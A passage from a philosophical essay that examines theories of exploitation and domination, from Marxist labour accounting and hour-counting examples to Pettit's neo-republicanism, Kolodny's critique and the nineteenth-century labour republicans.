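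They argue that other cases do not reduce to either pattern. An elderly man hires a migrant woman to do his housework for very little, knowing she has no better option and that he can dismiss her whenever he likes. He has a grown son, whose part in the arrangement varies.

In one version, the son lives elsewhere and receives the savings as a surprise gift, without knowing where the money came from. In another, he has been pressing his father for money. When his father says the house costs too much to run, the son tells him to cut costs, and later takes the money knowing how his father saved it. In a third, the son lives at home. He suggests hiring the woman, interprets between her and his father, eats the meals she cooks and wants the arrangement to continue, although his father sets the pay and conditions.

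Malmqvist and Szigeti argue that the son who receives a surprise gift benefits innocently. The son who presses for money is complicit and deserves blame, but he is not an exploiter. He doesn't set the wage, so he neither makes the unfair deal nor takes advantage of the woman's need. He can't hire or dismiss her either, so he doesn't dominate her. The son who lives at home is an exploiter, because he and his father exploit her together. Malmqvist and Szigeti take their account of acting together from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The two men share the intention to use her labour on terms that suit them, each adjusts his actions to the other's, and both know this.

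The distinction between the last two sons depends on this theory of joint action. On Christopher Kutz's much less demanding theory, people act together roughly when they knowingly contribute to an end they both have in mind. The son who presses for money might meet that standard, since both men aim to free up money for him. Malmqvist and Szigeti concede this but insist that the two sons would still differ morally, because only one of them intends the arrangement with the woman to succeed. They have good reason not to call every knowing beneficiary an exploiter, since extracting something from a vulnerable person is a different wrong from living on the proceeds, even if the second is also bad.

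In all their versions the father also gets his housework done, so none of them shows whether someone can exploit another person without gaining anything. Suppose he hires the woman only to clean his son's flat, out of a sense of duty, and gets neither money nor pleasure from it. He still obtains her labour on unfair terms and chooses how to use it, and it is hard to see why having her clean his son's flat rather than his own home would stop him from being an exploiter.

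This case may suggest that Tormey was right to require only that someone gain, but her wording is too loose. When the racist employer turns away one applicant, another gains by getting the job, but that does not make the first any more exploited. The gain would have to come from something the victim provided. Even with this restriction, the requirement excludes the sweatshop with worthless goods and the employer who burns the money. Asking who gained is still useful for tracing where the money went. In version A of the test case, the owner who collects seven dollars an hour without knowing about the hiring is in much the same position as the son who receives a surprise gift.

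### Exploiting without meaning to

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner denies that exploitation has to be intentional, so on his view a person can be an exploiter without intending to gain. Roughly, on his rights-based theory, an exchange is exploitative when one side gets less than it would have got if nobody had violated anyone's rights beforehand, and the other side gets the difference.

For example, one bidder at a car auction is willing to pay up to $10,000. A rival would have bid up to $8,000, but he was robbed that morning and stayed at home. The next bidder drops out at $5,000, so the car sells for about that instead of about $8,000. The robbery leaves the buyer $3,000 better off and the seller $3,000 worse off, though neither knew about it. If the buyer had known, the seller would have lost the same amount. So on a theory that locates exploitation in the injustice of the price,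 the buyer's state of mind is irrelevant.

Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, gives the best reply. Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, and a theory has to explain both the unfairness and the taking. Ferguson finds Steiner's account of the unfairness convincing but thinks it does not adequately explain the taking, and so includes exchanges that we would not ordinarily call exploitation. The bidder who knows nothing of the robbery got a windfall, but it sounds wrong to say he took advantage of the seller.

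The problem also arises in ordinary purchases, not just in odd auctions. Past thefts, conquests and frauds have affected who owns what almost everywhere, and therefore most prices. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, argues that nearly all moralised accounts of exploitation similarly imply that when you last bought breakfast or paid a bus fare, either you or the seller wrongfully exploited the other.

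Ferguson's own theory adds a condition about the exploiter's beliefs. The exploiter's egoistic preferences must be better satisfied because an uncorrected injustice has left the victim in a weak bargaining position, and the exploiter must truly believe this. *Exploitation's grounding problem* describes Ferguson's earlier view in the terms of criminal law. The unfairness is the *actus reus* (guilty act), and the *mens rea* (guilty mind) lies in the exploiter's mental state.

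Both parts of this condition exclude too much. The employer who underpays people to fund a hospital may have no egoistic preference at stake, but his workers have the same complaint. Requiring belief excuses an employer who has never wondered why his workers are so desperate, or who sincerely denies that anyone wronged them. A weaker requirement, that the exploiter knew *or should have known* that the terms were unfair, would include that employer and still excuse the bidder at the auction.

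An exploiter also doesn't have to think of what he is doing as exploitation. Malmqvist and Szigeti point out that people who do wrong seldom intend it as wrongdoing. The father in their example aims to get housework done cheaply, and it is enough that he intends to play his part in a deal that is in fact exploitative. The bidder in Steiner's argument did not mean to treat anyone unjustly, but he did mean to get a car for as little as possible, so the case is evidence against requiring an unjust intention, but not against requiring an intention to gain.

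The women who became teachers are a better example for that purpose. Law firms and medical schools could turn them away without intending to improve the schools that hired them as teachers, and those schools could have had no part in the refusals. The advantage came from the combination of these separate decisions, which no single employer had to plan.

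## Exploitation by an economic system

Exploitation that depends on a whole system, as it may have for the women who became teachers, is called structural, but the term can mean three different things. A system may make people exploitable, it may pressure people to exploit others, or it may itself exploit people. Only in the third case could there be exploitation without a person who takes unfair advantage.

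### People whom others can exploit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Matt Zwolinski's definition, which calls exploitation structural when it results from unjust "conditions that lie in the background of the exchange." For example, a seamstress might take a sweatshop job because her government has seized her family's farm. The factory owner exploits her, and the seizure makes this possible.

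In *Structural Exploitation*, Zwolinski (2011) concludes that background injustice should play "fairly little" part in deciding whether a sweatshop exploits anyone. He begins with the economists' defence that sweatshops do more for poor workers than most critics of sweatshops do. The critics reply that this compares the worker only with her position just before the deal and ignores how she came to be in it. In a footnote, Zwolinski considers the customers of a woman whose pimp forces her into prostitution. If everybody refused to hire her, the pimp would probably have no reason to coerce her, so each customer is partly responsible. But the coercion has already happened, and one customer's refusal may only make things worse for her.

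*Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (*Philosophy & Social Criticism*, 2025) sides with the critics. It works towards an account of "systemic exploitation" and objects that applied philosophers have often defined exploitation too narrowly, as a feature of single transactions, and so treated structural injustice as irrelevant to the moral explanation of exploitation. The footnote about the pimp gives this objection some support. The customer makes use of a situation he did not create, and so does the owner who hires the seamstress. The two sides still agree on a good deal, since even a sceptic about the owner's guilt can accept that seizing farms makes people easier to exploit.

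*Global Structural Exploitation* (McKeown 2016) discusses women who migrate from poor countries to rich ones to work as maids and carers. The International Labour Organization counted 52.6 million domestic workers worldwide in 2010, 19 million more than in the mid-1990s. Asking whether each woman's employer treats her unfairly would not explain why so many women end up in this work. McKeown therefore defines structural exploitation as the forced transfer of "productive powers" from groups in socially inferior positions, to the advantage of groups in superior ones. These powers include the ability to work and the ability to develop as an independent person, which long hours in someone else's house use up. She concedes that nobody can measure them as exactly as Marxists hoped to measure labour. Her definition includes many people whom other definitions miss, but it still requires a group that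 benefits.

### People under pressure to exploit

The philosopher Gabriel Wollner argues that exploitation can be "anonymous". In a passage that the Stanford entry quotes, he says that a structure exploits when someone's position in it means that, to maximise her revenue, "she has to take unfair advantage of others". Suppose two workshops compete for an order of shirts. One pays fair wages and has to charge twelve dollars a shirt, so it loses the order to the other, which pays badly and charges ten. The owner of the fair workshop must cut wages or lose the business, and a kinder owner in her place would face the same choice.

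Wollner's condition is very easy to meet, because it concerns only what someone must do to earn as much as possible. The man selling water in the desert meets it, since he has to take unfair advantage of the hiker to maximise his revenue, even though he could simply charge less. A workshop that would go bankrupt if it paid fairly is under far more pressure. Zwolinski notes that Jeremy Snyder, who thinks employers have a duty to pay their workers more, accepts that competition may make it impossible for some employers to pay what they should.

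Some economists would deny that competition can lead to exploitation. A. C. Pigou and Joan Robinson developed a definition under which an employer exploits workers by paying them less than the value their work adds at the margin, which never happens under perfect competition. The Stanford entry objects that moral argument, rather than a definition, should settle whether competitive markets exploit people.

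*Exploitation and the social economy* (Ferguson and Vrousalis, 2019) reports that Wollner defends his broader notion because it assigns responsibility properly, identifies the right remedies, and captures what people resist when they protest against exploitation. The shirt example supports him on remedies, since replacing one owner with another would achieve nothing, while a minimum wage that bound both workshops might help. But one can support a minimum wage for this reason without calling the market an exploiter. In the example, the owners still set the wages and obtain the cheap labour, even if the brand that buys the shirts makes most of the money.

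### Whether a system can gain

The claim that a system itself exploits people conflicts with the Stanford entry's warning against treating an arrangement as a beneficiary. Traditional marriage, for example, may allow husbands to live off their wives' unpaid work, but the husbands, not the institution, gain the free time. If an exploiter has to gain, and a set of rules has no interests to advance, then the rules are not the exploiter.

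One possible answer is that a system gains by growing. Marx thought that the surplus workers produce strengthens the power they work under. But growing isn't necessarily a benefit, since a fire grows by burning wood and doesn't profit from it. In other cases, the gain goes to people. Zwolinski notes that Marx described the French state around the time of Louis Bonaparte's 1851 coup as an "appalling parasitic body", which sounds like an exploiting system. But that state employed half a million officials, who are much more plausible beneficiaries than the state itself.

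A more promising approach is to read the charge that an economy is exploitative as a description of how it distributes work and goods, which may not require treating the system as a kind of person. One can likewise call a tax unfair without supposing that the tax gains anything. The Stanford entry says that exploitation can be a property of institutions whose rules unfairly benefit one group at the expense of another. This answers the objection, because the system no longer has to gain anything, but it still requires a group that does. Exploitation without any beneficiary would need a definition of being exploited that mentions no one who gains, and economists in the Marxist tradition have developed one.

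### Marx's surplus labour

Marx divided the working day into two parts. In the first, which he called necessary labour, a worker produces goods worth as much as her wage, which buys what she needs to live. The rest of the day is surplus labour, which produces goods for the employer and earns her nothing more. If five hours of an eight-hour day are necessary, the other three are surplus, and the rate of exploitation is three divided by five, or 60 per cent. A medieval serf could see this division because he did some of his work for himself and some for his lord, but a wage hides it by seeming to pay for the whole day.

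In Marx's theory, employers can exploit workers without cheating them. The employer pays the full market price of a day's labour, which is what it costs to keep a worker alive and fit for work, but a day's labour produces more than that. Workers accept this because they own no land or machines they could use to support themselves. Jeffrey Reiman, whose reading of Marx McKeown adopts, calls this structural force. People without property are forced to work for the owners, "though not necessarily forced by those people".

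Marx relied on the labour theory of value, which holds that labour is the source of all economic value. Most economists have abandoned the theory. It has no good way to compare skilled with unskilled work, and it can't explain why land has value even though nobody made it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff pointed out that one could construct a formally identical theory with corn in place of labour. G. A. Cohen argued that the charge of exploitation doesn't depend on the theory, because even if workers don't create value, they make the things that have value, and capitalists take some of those things.

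### Counting hours

John Roemer, Roberto Veneziani and Naoki Yoshihara keep Marx's interest in hours worked without relying on his theory of value. According to *The Theory of Exploitation as the Unequal Exchange of Labour* (Veneziani and Yoshihara, 2016), such accounts all compare the labour each person gives to the economy with the labour embodied in the goods they receive. Those who give more than they receive are exploited, those who give less are exploiters, and the rest are neither.

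The labour embodied in a good includes the labour embodied in its inputs. Suppose that growing a sack of corn takes three hours of fieldwork and a quarter of a sack of seed. If *v* is the labour embodied in a sack, then *v* = 3 + *v*/4, so *v* is four hours. In general, if a sack takes *L* hours of direct work and a fraction *a* of a sack as seed, then *v* = *L*/(1 − *a*).

These accounts describe a person's position in the whole economy and needn't specify who exploits whom. This makes them useful when there is no employer. A weaver who rents her loom and sells her own cloth works for nobody, but high rents and low prices may leave her working eight hours a day to buy goods that took five hours to make. Roemer even wrote that exploitation, as a social phenomenon, "need not imply, in principle, the existence of individual exploiters or exploited". Veneziani and Yoshihara do require every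 individual to count as exploited, an exploiter or neither, but they allow everyone to fall into the same category. They call an economy in which everybody is exploited "rather peculiar" but don't exclude it, because some classic definitions also permit it.

The accounts disagree about how to measure the labour a person receives. Jon Elster counts only the goods the person consumes, while other writers count everything the person's income could buy. Under the "New Interpretation" of Marx, developed by Gérard Duménil and Duncan Foley, a person's share of all the hours worked in the economy equals their share of national income.

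In *Exploitation: Theory and Empirics*, Girardi, Grau and colleagues (2025) derive an index of this general kind and apply it to the United States from 1975 to 2022. They find that inequality in exploitation grew more than inequality in income. Because the index accounts for working time, it can distinguish between two people with the same income when one works twice as long. They present it as a measure of well-being and inequality, and a bad score does not by itself show that anyone has wronged the person with that score.

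### Ten workers and thirty hours

In a hypothetical economy, ten people each work eight hours a day, for a total of 80 hours, and nobody else works. Each takes home goods that embody five hours of labor, for a total of 50. Hour-counting implies that, ignoring wear on tools, goods embodying the other 30 hours go elsewhere.

Suppose three idle owners consume the surplus in equal shares. Each receives ten hours of other people's labour and gives none. The workers are exploited and the owners are exploiters, as Marx would have said. Economic models often guarantee this kind of result. In *Exploitation, class income and welfare in a Sraffian economy with consumption preferences* (2026), for example, the capitalists' consumption absorbs whatever labour the workers' consumption leaves over, so the surplus always reaches somebody.

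Now suppose the 30 hours go into machines that no human owns or draws on, and these machines only make more machines. Each worker still gives eight hours and receives five. All ten workers are exploited, but no human exploits them.

Veneziani and Yoshihara (2012), in *Exploitation in Economies with Heterogeneous Preferences, Skills and Assets*, seem to rule this out. They favour the New Interpretation partly because it implies that some people are exploited if and only if others are exploiters, which they report does not hold in general for its main rivals. In their model, people's incomes add up to the whole national income, so the hours people receive add up to the hours they give. If one person receives fewer hours than they give, someone else must therefore receive more. But the model also assumes that every productive asset belongs to someone in it. With ownerless machines, the workers'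 incomes account for only 50 of the 80 hours. One could make the totals equal by listing the machines as a participant that gives nothing and receives 30 hours. However, every participant in the model has a welfare that depends on consumption and leisure, and these machines have no welfare.

Finally, suppose the workers own the machines in common. They still work eight hours and consume goods that embody five hours of labor. By Elster's definition, which counts only consumption, they are just as exploited as before. But they are investing in their own equipment, perhaps so that everyone can work seven hours a day next year. Comparing work with consumption therefore counts some people as exploited who are not.

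The table adds a variation in which the government taxes the workers to support people who cannot work.

| Where the 30 hours go | Hours each worker gives | Hours received, counting consumption | Hours received, counting income after tax | People who receive more than they give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle owners consume them | 8 | 5 | 5 | the owners |
| Into machines that no human owns or draws on | 8 | 5 | 5 | none |
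| Into machines that the workers own in common | 8 | 5 | 8 | none |
| To children and people too ill to work | 8 | 5 | 5 | the children and the ill |

### What the hours leave out

Counting income instead of consumption gives the right answer about the commonly owned machines, because each worker could have taken home eight hours' worth of goods but put three hours' worth into machines instead. This holds only if the workers really had that choice. If a state declared that the machines belonged to the people, but never let the people use them, sell them or vote on what the machines made, the workers would be in the same position as if nobody owned the machines. Control over the surplus therefore matters as well as legal ownership.

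The Stanford entry objects to Marx that taxing workers to support children and the infirm need not wrong them, even though they have to pay and don't get the goods back. If exploitation were only a matter of receiving more hours of labour than one gives, babies would also be exploiters. A defender might reply that the workers were once children and may one day fall ill, so the hours even out over a lifetime, but this doesn't cover support for someone whose disability prevents them from ever working. It is better to admit that need can justify a one-sided transfer, and to count an unequal exchange of labour as exploitation only if nothing justifies it.

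Reiman's structural force cannot by itself distinguish the owners from the children, because the tax is compulsory too. Nor does exploitation always require force. In an example from the Stanford entry, a government guarantees everyone's subsistence, so people work only for extra spending money, but an employer could still pay them unfairly. Roemer looked instead to the unjust distribution of productive assets, and later added that the exploiter must gain "by virtue of the labor of the exploited". Under his definition, the idle owners are exploiters if their ownership is unjust, while the children are not, because they don't live off property. But the definition cannot apply to the ownerless machines, since nobody gains from them. Veneziani and Yoshihara, in *Unequal Exchange, Assets, and Power*, also look beyond labor hours and find purely distributive approaches "not entirely compelling",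 and Vrousalis makes domination central to exploitation.

A workable definition might combine several of these ideas. On this definition, people are exploited if they give labour whose benefits do not return to them, have no control over where those benefits go, and accept these terms because the system denies them a fair alternative, and if neither someone's need nor any other good reason justifies the transfer. The people who build the ownerless machines could meet all four conditions, for example if the rules reserved all the land for machine-building, so that they could get food only by working on the machines.

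Whether to call this exploitation depends on why an unequal exchange of labour matters. Veneziani and Yoshihara quote Ziyad Husami's formula, on which a worker is exploited when the labour he contributes "does not return to him in another form", and Reiman, for whom counting labour is a way of tracking how someone "undergoes a loss that ends up a gain to another". These workers meet Husami's condition but not Reiman's, since nobody gains from their loss. Husami's formula fits their complaint better, because if idle owners began to live off the machines, the workers would have someone to resent, but their hours, pay and lack of a fair alternative would be the same. The drawback of his formula is that it counts these workers as exploited even though they have no exploiter, and most people use "exploited" to imply one.

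Waste is harder to classify. In version D of the test case, the surplus disappears into fees and duplicated orders. Suppose, similarly, that 30 of the 80 hours produce nothing usable. Michio Morishima's definition compares the hours people work with the fewest hours needed to produce the goods they buy. Each worker works eight hours but buys goods that could have been produced in five, so the workers are exploited. The New Interpretation spreads all 80 hours over the goods actually produced. Since the workers receive all of these goods, each gets the equivalent of eight hours' labor for eight hours' work, and nobody is exploited.

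Under the New Interpretation, exploitation does not result from inefficiency. Veneziani and Yoshihara present this as a feature, and they have a point. If ten islanders farm by an outdated method and eat everything they grow, they work longer than they need to, but they are not exploited. The workers in version D have a complaint that the islanders lack, because these workers did not choose the wasteful arrangement and cannot change it. The difference lies in who has power over the terms of work, and counting hours does not reveal it.

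## Domination as an agent's uncontrolled power

Neo-republicans define domination in terms of the power people hold over one another, regardless of what it produces or who gains from it. Their best-known definition is Philip Pettit's from 1997, which Dorothea Gädeke quotes in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020). Under this definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in certain choices the other can make. Pettit uses several of these words in special senses.

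### Interference, control and choice

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, lists three ways of interfering with a choice. If a courier wants to take Sunday off, her manager can remove the option by abolishing Sunday leave, replace it with a worse one by fining her a day's pay for taking it, or misrepresent it by lying about whether she is entitled to it. A credible threat to do any of these also counts as interference. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains that an offer she can refuse does not count, because it only adds an option. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, notes that this creates a difficulty for Pettit's account when an employer offers a jobless person very low pay and terrible conditions. An offer of three dollars an hour can be exploitative without dominating anyone, and domination begins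 only once the worker has the job and the employer can fire her at will.

Isaiah Berlin pictured freedom as a set of open doors, and Pettit adds that people are still unfree if a doorkeeper could shut the doors whenever he liked. In Pettit's view, the doorkeeper must know that he can, because someone who is unaware of having the means to interfere does not strictly have the power to do so. The people he dominates need not know about his power. In version A of the test case, then, an owner who has never heard of the hiring does not yet dominate the workers, even if one phone call would end their jobs.

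"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not capricious or unjustified. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) notes that Pettit has since replaced the word with "uncontrolled". Simpson gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes by withholding the key, but he does not dominate the drinker, because he is following the drinker's terms. He would dominate the drinker if he withheld it for his own reasons, even kind ones. A powerful person's conscience does not count as a check, because they could ignore it. Pettit makes an exception for inner obstacles that disable someone, such as a phobia. Otherwise the check must come from outside, for example from a court or a trade union.

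Some choices also matter more than others. Anyone can frustrate your plans by taking the last seat in a café, but Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties. These are the choices that people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without the others' power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference.

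### Neither interference nor profit

The usual example of domination without interference is a slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, objects that no slave has an owner who never interferes. That seems right about slavery as it existed, since a slave who walked away could expect to be pursued. But the argument doesn't depend on slavery. Pettit describes an employer who could fire people for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets them say what they like at election time. Nobody interferes with these employees, but they can speak freely only because their employer allows it.

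Other critics, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that domination requires using power. If Columbus had only sailed along the coasts of the Americas and never landed, it would be odd to call this European domination, even though Europeans could still have conquered the people there. The example shows that "domination" can also mean conquest, but unused power can still be harmful, because an employee has reason to watch what she says even if her employer has never fired anyone.

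Domination does not require profit either, as the loss-making plantation showed. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, remark that not every slave master benefited on balance from owning slaves. The employer who burns his takings also dominates his workers, because they depend on his permission just as much as they would if he kept the money. We can recognize this without deciding whether burning the money benefits him.

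Removing the agent, however, ends the agent's domination. If a slaveholder dies and the law frees his slaves, he no longer dominates them, even if a distant merchant goes on profiting for years from the cotton they picked.

### The argument for an agent

Neo-republicans hold that only an agent can dominate. One argument for this agency condition, which draws on the Stanford entry's discussion, has four steps:

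1. Domination is a complaint that people have against others.
2. Bad weather and disease can ruin lives, but by themselves they give nobody a complaint against others.
3. A master differs from a storm in having a will, so he could decide to treat people otherwise.
4. Therefore, whatever dominates people must have a will.

The idea that domination is a complaint goes back at least to Pettit's *The Domination Complaint* (2005). Unlike a master, a storm has no will and is not a human product, and either difference could explain why nobody has a complaint against it. Property laws, pay scales and customs about women's work also have no will, but people made them and could change them. The example of the weather therefore does not settle whether domination requires a specific dominator, as the Stanford entry points out.

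A new technology may make people's hard-earned skills worthless without anyone intending it. On Pettit's recent account of complaints, these people have a complaint against the state if it could help them and fails to, and the only one to complain to may be a bystander who is able to put things right. If Pettit is right, people's complaint about their situation does not show that any agent put them in it or has power over them.

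Pettit's distinction between two kinds of possibility supports the agency condition better. It is possible *for* a slaveholder to have a slave whipped, because he only has to decide to, whereas it is merely possible *that* some stranger will one day acquire the same power. A mere possibility should worry people only to the extent that it is likely, but the slave has a complaint about his master's power however unlikely the master is to use it. A flood is also a mere possibility, so people in a valley that almost never floods have almost nothing to worry about. When a threat doesn't depend on anyone's will, its likelihood seems to be all that matters, although structural critics such as Gädeke would deny this of social norms that give some people a lower standing.

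Having a will may still not be enough to make something a dominator. A wolf has aims and acts on what it perceives, but a shepherd has no more of a complaint against the wolf than against the snow. If being dominated gives someone a complaint against the dominator, the dominator may have to be something that can be held responsible for what it does.

### Companies, teams and crowds

Pettit himself sets a lower standard, close to List's three conditions for agency. A robot, one of Pettit's examples, can meet it, and so can a corporation. In a book they wrote together, List and Pettit call a corporation a group agent because its organisation enables it to form fairly consistent judgements and purposes and act on them. A company can therefore dominate its staff just as a single boss can.

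People can also act together without being so organised. Frank Lovett calls people a latent team if they have already solved, or are about to solve, the coordination problems that stand in the way of joint action. His article with Pettit uses the term "capable team" for much the same thing.

| Kind of collection | Example | What connects the members | Can it dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitude | shoppers whose purchases move a price | no common purpose | no |
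| Merely possible team | two neighbours who would each like to attack a jogger | matching wishes that neither knows about | no |
| Latent team | rich diners faced with a homeless man who wants to use the restroom | each expects the others to help throw him out | yes |
| Group agent | a company | procedures for deciding and acting together | yes |

By this classification, the separate systems in version D of the test case are a multitude. They have no common purpose and do not expect support from one another, so they do not jointly dominate the workers, however badly the workers fare.

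### The coalition problem

Neo-republicans need to separate latent teams from merely possible ones because of what Keith Dowding called the coalition problem. Whatever you want to do, some set of other people could stop you if they joined forces. If this were enough to dominate you, nobody could escape domination, and it would be hard to call domination an injustice. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination".

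Simpson illustrates the problem with a story about a slave who has three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. All three are benevolent. Neo-republicans say that one master's benevolence does not make a slave free, so Simpson sees no reason why the benevolence of three should. In his more realistic example, a young Dalit, from the group once called "untouchable", draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this, but all the villagers have since come to reject caste, and he draws water without fearing danger. Only their consciences have changed, and neo-republicans don't accept conscience as a check on power. Simpson concludes that the villagers still dominate him, and that anyone who lives among other people is dominated in the same way.

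Lovett and Pettit reply that a group's abilities depend on more than its members' strength and wishes. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of the people living nearby are strong enough to overpower her together. Even if two of them want to, they can't act as a pair until each knows what the other wants and both have some plan, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out is risky, because most people would be appalled by the suggestion. The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century don't have this problem. When a Black man walks in, they all know that if one of them orders him out, the others will back him up, so they dominate him even before anyone speaks.

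This is a good answer to the example of the well. When the villagers give up caste, each of them also stops expecting that others would join an attack. A villager who went back to the old view would be acting alone, and the Dalit, who is strong and carries a knife, could defend himself against one man. The answer works less well for the three masters, who could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters. But if the masters have no such agreement yet, they say, he has reason to fear that the masters will form a dominating team, not that they already are one. It is hard to see why whether the slave is dominated should depend on an agreement the masters could reach at any moment.

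Simpson also argues that if citizens together are strong enough to restrain their government, they must be strong enough to persecute any one citizen. Pettit answers that citizens can act together only where they have a ready-made plan, such as an election or an accepted form of protest. Drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly prevent collisions, but those rules give them no plan for attacking cyclists together. But elections are more flexible than the rules of the road, since a majority can use them to put a persecuting party in power. So Pettit's answer also depends on constitutional limits on what the winners can do.

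### Control or published rules

For Pettit, control over the powerful prevents domination. Lovett, in his earlier work, thought it was enough for reliable and publicly known rules to constrain them. The Stanford entry quotes a case he used to defend this view. One group has unconstrained power over the rest of a society and uses it for its own benefit. The others are too weak to challenge the group, so they ask only that its privileges be written down and enforced impartially by independent judges. The group agrees, because the rules will favour it anyway.

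Lovett thought this would reduce domination, even though the weaker groups had no say in the rules. He even said that racial segregation in the American South and apartheid in South Africa might have ceased to be systems of domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though they would still have been oppressive for other reasons. On Pettit's view, the weaker groups would still be dominated, because they have no control over those who make the rules.

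Lovett's rules do make a difference. If an employer publishes and follows a rule that it will dismiss people only after a third late arrival, a punctual worker no longer has to worry about the manager's moods. But if the employer can rewrite the rule whenever it likes, her job depends on its will as much as before. The Stanford entry adds that laws can restrain individual members of a powerful group while strengthening the group as a whole, as under segregation. Lovett's 2022 book, *The Well-Ordered Republic*, makes the more modest claim that any public constraint on one person's ability to frustrate another's choices may help to reduce domination. This is easier to accept because it allows that the remaining power may still be large.

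A variation on Lovett's case creates a problem for Pettit. Suppose the people who wrote the privileges into law are long dead, and nobody now has the power to change the law. The favoured group still lives well at the others' expense, but none of its members can treat the others however they like. If only an agent with discretion can dominate, nobody dominates the disadvantaged group. This is the reverse of the case where a slave owner makes a loss, because here some people gain but nobody rules. If the favoured group lives off the others' labour, "exploitation" would describe the situation better than "domination".

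### Power or inferiority

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that neo-republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery and caste. In his view, people have a claim against being placed below another person in a social hierarchy, whether that person has more power, more authority or more unearned regard. Not every hierarchy is objectionable. Icardi's list of "tempering factors" includes limits on when and where someone is in charge (as with flight attendants and passengers), limits on what they can demand (as with teachers and students), and the possibility of leaving.

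Kolodny objects that neo-republicans worry about what might happen in another possible world, when they should worry about how people actually relate to one another. He also objects to their concern with subjection to any will, including a company's. He thinks that only another human being can be someone's superior, and that ranking a person below a collective body would be "a kind of category mistake". Citizens can still have a complaint about the state's power, because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

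Pettit replies that power is a fact about the actual world. An employer who can fire you at will has that power today, whatever he does with it. Pettit agrees that a company cannot outrank a person, but sees no reason why it could not dominate one. He also objects to Kolodny's own account, on which people are subordinate only if the stronger party uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker party submits to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted this power, Pettit argues, Kolodny would have to say that Nora's problem was solved, although the law had not changed. On that account, Nora could even end her subordination herself by being defiant, and would be partly to blame if she did not.

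Pettit's reply about possibility is convincing, but the example of Nora does not show that inferiority is unimportant. Pettit quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that so much is wrong with slavery and caste that their wrongness is "heavily overdetermined". Both theories can therefore explain these examples. Cases of equal power distinguish the theories better. Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally fast gunslingers in a lawless place and says that they dominate each other. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae treats inferior status as central to domination and argues that counting cases of equal power as domination makes it harder to claim that domination is always objectionable, even at first sight.

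Pettit's and Kolodny's theories also differ about employment by a company. Suppose a company can dismiss a worker at will, but its managers are friendly and treat her as an equal. She still has reason to be careful about what she says. Pettit can explain this by the company's power over her, whereas Kolodny has to find human beings behind the company who are her superiors. Version B of the test case has no such people, so on Kolodny's theory the workers have no superior to complain about. On Pettit's theory, they can still complain of domination if the software that hires and fires them is the right kind of agent.

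## Domination by social structures

Pettit and Kolodny mostly discuss people who already have a boss, a husband or a master. In nineteenth-century America, a group of workers and reformers argued that domination begins before anyone hires the worker. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls them labour republicans because they extended the republican idea of freedom to cover work. Most were connected with the Knights of Labor, then the country's largest workers' organisation. If they were right, either the worker is dominated by people she has never met, or an economy's rules can dominate her without any person doing so.

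### Free to choose a master

In the 1880s, some sugar plantations in Louisiana paid workers fifty cents a day in pasteboard tickets, which they could spend only at overpriced plantation stores. Gourevitch (2015), in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth*, explains that the tickets bound workers to one employer. The Knights of Labor demanded wages in currency, but they did not think cash would make workers free. Workers with cash could leave one planter for another, but they could not refuse every planter, because they had to eat and had no land or tools of their own.

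Someone selling labour cannot wait long for a better price, unlike someone selling cloth. A union can support its members while they hold out for better terms, but not forever. The labour republicans therefore compared wage workers with the independent artisans of earlier decades. Artisans also had to earn a living, but they could do so with their own tools and took wage work only occasionally, for extra money. Ira Steward, one of the movement's writers, remarked that workers who were free enough to make contracts would be "too free to need contracts".

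The labour republicans also objected to the terms employers could dictate to people with no alternative, and to the orders workers had to obey once hired. Neo-republicans can easily explain the complaint about orders, since an employer who can fire people at will has power over them. But a woman who is still looking for work has no employer, so if someone already dominates her, it is not her future boss.

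### Many masters

Gourevitch argues that the dominators are all the people who defend a distribution of property that leaves most people without any. He denies that the structure itself is an agent. *Up Close and Personal*, a paper about domination at work, describes his comparison with ancient Rome. Roman citizens upheld slavery even if they owned no slaves, for example by catching runaways, so each slave had many masters. Gourevitch thinks that a worker also has many masters, who need not know that she exists as long as they mean to defend the private ownership of land, factories and tools.

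*Up Close and Personal* objects that it is unclear where the list of masters ends. A think-tank employee who writes in praise of free markets also defends the distribution of property. So does a worker who upholds the laws that force her to look for paid work, which would make her one of her own masters. The paper proposes instead that all these people help to cause domination, but that only the boss dominates.

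The facilitation view holds that social structures help agents to dominate but do not themselves dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this name from the philosopher Rafeeq Hasan. Pettit, for example, accepts that marriage law usually explains why husbands have power over their wives. But he does not count the law as a dominator, because it is not an agent, so he considers an unmarried woman only at risk of domination.

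The facilitation view counts few dominators, but it still gives people a reason to change property law. If having a boss with unchecked power is bad, so are laws that force people to find one. Pettit has suggested that a basic income could end domination at work by making it easy to quit. Gourevitch objects that people would still have to work for somebody. *Up Close and Personal* points out that one can reject Pettit's suggestion without any concept of structural domination. Workers would still lose a lot by quitting, and nobody would believe a threat to quit over a minor dispute, so bosses would keep much of their power.

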